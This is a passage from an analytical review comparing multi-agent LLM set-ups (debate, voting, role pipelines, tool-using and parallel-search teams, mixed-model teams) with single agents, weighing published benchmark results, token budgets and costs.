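The vote won with a third as many model calls. For Qwen, however, the vote's whole lead came from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, debate was ahead by an average of 1.3 points.

The measured accuracy of individual agents only partly fits the martingale. For Qwen, it stayed nearly constant from round to round on four benchmarks but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The published averages also appear to begin after the first round of revision. On arithmetic, single answers from Qwen were right 81.4% of the time, while the average after that round was 54.0%. Most of the loss in accuracy may therefore have occurred during the first exchange, before the published averages begin.

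Another of their experiments suggests that some of the early gains from debate may have come from answers that were easier for a program to read, rather than from better reasoning. When they extracted GSM8K answers with the method from the 2023 debate study, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told every agent to finish with its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

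The theory suggests that debate needs a rule that protects correct answers. Under one such rule, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the previous majority. This raised Qwen's two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, about the same as the simple vote. Using the answer key to lock in correct answers raised the average to 82.9% after five rounds, but a real system has no such key.

### Equal thinking budgets on multi-hop questions

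Tran and Kiela compared debate with a single agent that reasoned in one long chain of thought. The agent made one call with no separate critique, so they did not compare debate with a self-refinement loop. They used FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

Their argument against teams uses the data processing inequality, a theorem about information. If an agent turns its full context *C* into a message *M*, the message can't contain more information about the correct answer *Y* than the context did:

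*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If a document says that a bridge opened in 1932 and an agent's summary leaves out the date, the next agent can't recover it from the summary. A perfect reasoner with the whole document would therefore do at least as well as one with only the summary.

Real models reason imperfectly, so a message can still help a model use information it already has, as a chain of thought does. Debaters who all receive the original question also lose less information than an agent who receives only a summary. The theorem shows that a team has no automatic advantage in information, but it doesn't establish which method will work better for a particular model.

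In the debate, two agents answered separately, then each criticised and improved the other's answer, and a judge chose between the results. The agents passed on only their final answers, not their reasoning, which may have made criticism harder. The methods had the same total limit on thinking tokens, excluding prompts and final answers. These scores average four models over both sets of questions:

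| Thinking budget | One long chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Most of debate's lead at 100 tokens came from the two Gemini models, for which the budget is a guide rather than a strict limit. The single chain was ahead at every larger budget, but by less than a point at the two largest. It also stopped much earlier. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B averaged 1,462 tokens in a single chain and 4,465 in a debate.

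Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on MuSiQue. With a budget of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% with a single chain. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which suggests that much of debate's advantage came from getting the model to think more.

The theory also implies that teams could catch up when a single agent has trouble using its context. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting Qwen3-30B's reasoning text just before it answered. They compared the single agent with a sequential pipeline of agents, not with a debate. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the pipeline did better at 70%. Masking words had a similar effect, but deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences gave the pipeline no clear advantage.

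The pipeline may have kept working despite heavy damage because each agent passed on a fresh written output, which gave the next agent a cleaner starting point. The experiment is only indirect evidence about long or confusing source documents, because it damaged the model's reasoning, not the question.

### A small lead for debate on a larger model

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested 34 configurations of four methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B. One of the methods was mixture-of-agents, in which several agents answer a question, each later layer of agents reads the previous layer's answers and writes improved ones, and a final agent combines the results into one answer. In the main experiments, every agent was a copy of the same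 model.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 answer | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 answers each | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

At comparable compute, debate and mixture-of-agents scored 1.3 and 2.7 points higher than self-consistency, respectively. Self-refinement scored below a single chain of thought. In its critique step, the model was prompted for feedback that "suggests a clear improvement", with no option to approve the answer, which probably encouraged it to change correct answers.

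Each score has a margin of error of about three points, which is larger than either lead. Wunderlich and colleagues point to similar patterns across neighbouring configurations, a second benchmark and a smaller model, which makes a real advantage more plausible. But they tried many more configurations of the team methods than of self-consistency, so the best team scores had more chances to benefit from luck.

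Debate accuracy rose with up to four agents and then declined. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more agents. Mixture-of-agents kept improving up to five agents and four layers, possibly because each layer receives only the previous layer's answers, whereas debaters' prompts also include earlier exchanges. A fifth layer brought no further gain.

### Model, budget and context

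Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. A stronger model may be better at recognising a good argument in another agent's answer, and debate looked most useful with Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B did worse in debate than when its agents revised alone. The quality of the answers being read also matters. In the most accurate mixture-of-agents set-up, replacing the final 70B agent with an 8B one lowered accuracy only from 71.4% to 69.6%, while replacing all the earlier agents lowered it to 52.9%.

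The studies also measure budgets differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time on a particular set of graphics processors, with formulas in which writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. Most of debate's extra tokens are input, so the gap between debate and solitary revision is much smaller in estimated running time than in total tokens. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision, but with the 12.5-to-1 weighting it would take only about 1.4 times as long. Tran and Kiela don't count input, but they make the debaters share a limit on thinking, which can leave each agent with too little room to think at small budgets.

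At the start of a debate, agents with separate contexts can't copy one another's first mistakes, so they may explore different solutions, while a single chain of reasoning can commit to a bad idea early. This advantage shrinks once the agents read the same answers, because their contexts become more alike. A single chain keeps all its reasoning in one context and loses no information in messages between agents, which may suit questions that require connecting several facts. A self-refinement loop also keeps that information, but it has to reread a draft that may be wrong.

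Wunderlich and colleagues compared debate with a vote over first answers and with a single self-refinement loop. They did not test a control in which several agents revise alone and then vote, which beat debate in every main comparison on the 7B and 8B models. The 1.3-point lead of their debate could therefore come from giving each agent a second attempt rather than from what the agents told one another.

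## Comparisons with role-based and tool-using teams

If every agent in a role pipeline runs on the same model, researchers can test what the separate agents contribute by having that model play each role in turn. Other teams search in parallel, split up material that is too long for one prompt, or combine different models, none of which a single model refining one draft can do.

### One model in every role

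*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* describes a team's workflow as a graph. Each node is an agent with a model, instructions and perhaps tools, and the edges determine which agent acts next. If every agent runs on the same model, a program can replace them all with one conversation. At each step, the program adds the instructions for the next role, and the model replies as planner, worker or checker.

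The paper's Proposition 1 gives three conditions for an exact simulation:

1. A tool always has the same effect when it gets the same input.
2. The rule that picks the next agent depends only on the visible conversation and the tools' results.
3. The model chooses its tokens deterministically, as in greedy decoding, or both systems use the same random numbers.

Under these conditions, every possible transcript has the same probability in both systems. The proof is by induction. Both systems start with the same question. If their histories, *h*, match after some number of steps, the rule picks the same agent, with instructions *p*, so both systems draw the next message from the same distribution, *b*(· | *p*, *h*), where *b* is the model. The tools also respond in the same way, so the histories still match after the next step.

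The third condition is stronger than necessary for the conclusion. Two systems that sample independently from the same distribution are equally likely to produce any given transcript. They need shared random numbers only if their transcripts must match word for word.

A more important assumption is that both systems give the model the same instructions and history. The experiments don't satisfy it, so the proposition doesn't predict their results. Separate agents receive only the text the program passes to them, but the single conversation keeps everything and appends each role's instructions at the end. A checker that would have received only the question and the solution now also receives the plan and the instructions used to produce it. With an open model, Qwen-3 8B, the input for one workflow grew from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens per problem.

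The extra history preserves details that a short message would leave out, but it exposes every role to contextual drag and removes the fresh context that a separate reviewer would have. If a workflow generates three solutions and then picks one, the attempts are also not independent, because the model writes the second and third with the first in its context.

### The saving from a shared context

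In a single conversation, each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so the model can keep its intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a KV cache and process only the new ones.

Suppose a question is 300 tokens long, and a planner, a worker and a checker each have 50 tokens of instructions and write 300 tokens. Separate agents that read the question and all earlier replies process 350, 650 and 950 input tokens, or 1,950 in total. In one conversation, each step adds 350 new input tokens, for a total of 1,050. Both arrangements write 900 tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token and rereading stored text is free, the single conversation costs 14% less than the separate agents.

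Separate agents can also get some of this saving if they run on the same model and their prompts begin with the same text. Different models can't share a cache because each computes its own intermediate results.

The same paper introduces OneFlow, which searches for workflows that suit a single conversation. It builds on AFlow's search, with one model proposing changes to a workflow and another making the proposals cheaper. The resulting workflows tend to have fewer agents with longer instructions. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the total cost of all six test sets, excluding the cost of the search.

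| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | HotPotQA | DROP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 89.1 | 72.6 | 87.0 | 51.3 | 71.1 | 66.2 | – |
| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1 | 78.8 | 93.6 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 83.1 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one conversation | 91.1 | 78.8 | 92.9 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 81.1 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 53.4 | 73.5 | 81.1 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one conversation | 92.1 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 81.7 | $1.71 |

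The researchers conclude that a single agent matches or slightly exceeds separate agents. This fairly describes the OneFlow results, but not those for AFlow. When run in one conversation, AFlow's workflows scored lower on four of the six benchmarks, including by 3.7 points on HotPotQA, and were 1.2 points lower on average. OneFlow's tie on HotPotQA is weak evidence because the token counts are also identical, so that workflow probably consisted of a single call and had nothing to merge.

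Most of the saving comes from shorter workflows. Replacing AFlow's designs with OneFlow's cut the cost by $4.14, and moving OneFlow's designs into one conversation cut it by another $0.43. The costs for single conversations are theoretical. The researchers counted each message in the finished conversation once, as if rereading it cost nothing. The paper's $0.53 cost for AFlow's single conversation on HotPotQA also looks wrong, since the token counts imply about $0.98.

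They measured actual speed only with Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval, where the saving mostly disappeared. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per problem in one conversation and 55.0 with separate calls. OneFlow's took 4.8 seconds in one conversation and 4.3 with separate calls, and the single conversation got through 31% fewer problems per second. Accuracy was higher in one conversation, rising from 86.8% to 90.5% for AFlow and from 87.0% to 87.4% for OneFlow. On TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks that require tools, one conversation matched the separate agents' success rate at a lower estimated cost.

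These workflows can include votes and code execution as well as criticism, so the single conversation is a richer baseline than Self-Refine. It is also a better match for a role pipeline. For the five-role pipeline on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, this baseline could have helped show whether accuracy fell because of the roles themselves or because the agents lost information in their messages.

### Tool-using agents on six benchmarks

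A role-playing model still mostly works on self-contained questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested agents that have to act, read the results and act again. The paper is the published version of their 2025 preprint on scaling agent systems. It covers 260 configurations, which combine six benchmarks, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five arrangements:

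- **Single agent:** one agent uses the tools for up to ten steps.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator gives tasks to three agents and checks their work.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

The preprint gives the average success rates below. The independent scores for the first three benchmarks come from rounded percentage changes.

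| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
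| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | – |

Centralised teams did 80.8% better than the single agent in finance, while independent teams did 70% worse on the Minecraft benchmark PlanCraft. The difference fits the structure of the tasks. Several agents can assess a merger in parallel, with one reading the news, another studying company filings and a third looking at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into the grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was needed.

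According to the published abstract, the researchers held compute budgets constant, and the preprint gives an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The preprint's efficiency figures are hard to reconcile with this. Dividing each success rate by the successes per 1,000 tokens implies that centralised teams used about 3.1 times as many tokens as the single agent, and hybrid teams about 4.8 times as many. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, but the extra tokens could explain part of their gain in finance.

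Kim and colleagues found that the single agent's accuracy was the most robust predictor of whether a team would help. In Kim and colleagues' preprint, a regression estimates the effect of adding agents as

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's accuracy in standardised units. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.17, or about 45% accuracy. Below that threshold more agents should help, and above it they should hurt. The threshold gave the right prediction in 94% of validation cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which is 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark.

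The published paper calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle, and there are good reasons for caution. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 estimate is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The result that stays significant, that higher single-agent accuracy goes with higher scores in general, doesn't by itself show that teams help less. Chance can also make teams seem to help strong agents less, because with only 20 tasks, a single agent that gets lucky looks both strong and hard to improve on.

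Some results differed from the averages. Debate helped on WorkBench even though the single agent was well above the threshold, and an orchestrator hurt performance on Terminal-Bench even though the single agent was well below it. The full regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus it always predicted the hybrid, which was never the best.

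The single agent in this study does not run a Self-Refine loop. It gets feedback from its tools after each action, but it has no separate step for criticising and rewriting a finished answer. The study therefore doesn't measure how much of the gain in finance would remain against an agent that reviewed its report, noticed that it had ignored the filings and went back for them.

The arithmetic of fixing and breaking answers also applies when a team replaces a single agent. A break-even accuracy of 45% would mean that the team corrects wrong answers at about 0.8 times the rate at which it spoils correct ones.

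### Parallel search

Finance questions benefit from a team because several agents can gather information at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025) describes such a team, in which a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 divides a question among subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them by splitting up the search, while a single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

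On Anthropic's internal evaluation, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. That gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic also estimates, in an account quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

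Anthropic attributes the success of such teams mainly to using enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a team beats a single agent with the same token budget. However, a single agent may be unable to use that budget well if all its searches must share one context.

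Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, provide a more controlled test with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each task asks for a table of facts about many items. In the team, a lead agent can only hand out subtasks, and subagents search the web in parallel, each in its own context. All of them run on the same model. These are the F1 scores for individual table entries:

| Model | Single agent | Team |
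|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for these tasks | 28.1% | 40.0% |

The first row is the cleaner comparison because both sides use the same model weights. The trained team came close to the 41.3% scored by a single agent running on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. But it was further behind on complete rows (15.3% against 20.7%), and neither system got more than 0.4% of whole tables right.

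Xu and colleagues also gave the single agent more steps, but these soon stopped helping, while adding subagents continued to help. Extra work alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the team's lead. A self-refining agent would face the same limit. It could notice during its critique that 20 rows were missing, but it would still have to search for them one after another in a growing context.

Parallel work is less useful when the parts depend on one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

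### Material too long for one context

Splitting a long document among agents gives each one less to read, but the agents then have to pass on what they found, and a summary may omit something that matters later. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their model, splitting the work is worthwhile once the accuracy saved by shorter contexts exceeds the accuracy lost in handoffs.

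Suppose an agent that reads a full year's ledger handles 80% of entries correctly, and an agent that reads one month handles 95%. If the handoffs preserve the necessary information for 95% of entries, the team gets about 90% right (0.95 × 0.95), which is better than the single agent. If they preserve it for only 80%, the team gets 76%, which is worse. Anchan and Sen measured both the gain from reading less and the loss from handoffs on a ledger-reconciliation task, using only single-agent and handoff runs. Measurements like these could help a developer decide whether a team is worth building.

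The model also covers the choice between parallel samples and longer thinking by one agent. Samples from one language model tend to fail together on some questions, and voting cannot correct those failures. If the samples share failures on 10% of questions and one agent's error rate levels off at 15% as it thinks longer, parallel sampling eventually becomes more accurate. Longer thinking is more accurate if the two figures are reversed.

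This account fits the experiment in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, where a pipeline outperformed a single agent only after the agent's reasoning text was heavily damaged. Ordinary self-refinement adds text to an already long context. A program could instead have one model read the parts in turn and keep notes. This avoids the long prompt, but the notes lose information, much as a team's messages do, and reading the parts in turn takes longer than reading them in parallel.

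### Models with different mistakes

Copies of one model offer little protection against that model's mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested this on 529 estimation questions, where a team can average its members' guesses. Five copies of one model reduced random error only as much as 1.04 to 1.32 independent agents would. A mixed pool of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had an error of 1.45, against 1.80 for its best member alone. If one model tends to guess too high and another too low, averaging cancels part of both errors. These results come from the first round of answers, so the gain did not require discussion.

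*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two agents with different models and personas outperformed 16 identical agents in both voting and debate. This is good evidence against adding more copies of the same agent, but weaker evidence that the mixture outperforms the best model in it.

On multiple-choice questions, different models often agree even when they are wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined teams of 30 agents, divided equally among Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, on MMLU-Hard. The correlation between agents was 0.879 within a family and 0.834 across families. By the formula for correlated votes, 30 agents from one family are equivalent to 1.13 independent agents, and the mixed team is equivalent to about 1.17.

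Small mixed teams have also done badly in debate, scoring below their best same-model counterpart in six of eight comparisons in *The Cost of Consensus*. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while debating mixtures scored 2 points higher. A weaker Claude model directing stronger ones scored 42%, but it is unclear whether this beat the all-strong team, whose score the preprint gives as 32% in one place and implies is 43% in another.

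Mixing models can still save money. In a pilot from the OneFlow paper, AFlow designed workflows that used both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table shows the average score and total cost over the same six benchmarks.

| Workflow | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow, GPT-4o-mini | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | $22.83 |
| AFlow, both models | 79.5 | $6.40 |
| OneFlow, GPT-4o-mini in one conversation | 79.4 | $1.71 |

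The mixed workflow nearly matched the Claude workflow at 28% of its cost. OneFlow on the cheaper model did about as well at a much lower cost, but it used a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models. The researchers say the mixed workflows were imperfectly optimised and expect well-designed mixtures to be useful, for instance by sending only the hard problems to a stronger model.

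Teams may help more on long tasks. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes teams of different models that share intermediate notes through a common memory. Every model did better in the team than alone. The weaker ones gained more than ten points, and the strongest, Kimi, gained a few. These gains include the benefit of the other agents' extra work.

The value of mixing models also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models were positively correlated on a route-finding problem (0.38 to 0.50). On a molecule-design task the correlations were negative (−0.45 to −0.20), so one model often did well where another did badly. A developer can measure these correlations on a few dozen examples before paying for a second model.

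### Variety of ideas

In open-ended work such as brainstorming, a team's separate contexts might help by letting each agent start afresh, but they can also be a handicap because several copies of one model may all begin with the same obvious idea. A single agent can see its earlier ideas and deliberately avoid them.

Communication between agents doesn't necessarily make a team's ideas more varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that groups in which some agents had authority over others produced a narrower range of ideas. It also found that stronger models produced better individual ideas but added less and less variety as they generated more.

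Showing a model earlier ideas helps only if it uses them as a list of things to avoid. Otherwise they can make its new ideas less varied, as happened when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given copies of its own earlier reply. Asking for something different from the ideas so far may therefore work better than the usual instruction to improve the last draft, which encourages the model to stay close to that draft.

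Teams that refine a shared solution can lose variety in the same way. *The Interaction Tax* compared MAgICoRe, a multi-agent refinement method, with taking the best of several independent attempts. On the route-finding problem, MAgICoRe's routes were 5% longer with Gemini and 7% longer with GPT-4o. A program can measure a route's length exactly, so it can pick the best attempt without a critic.
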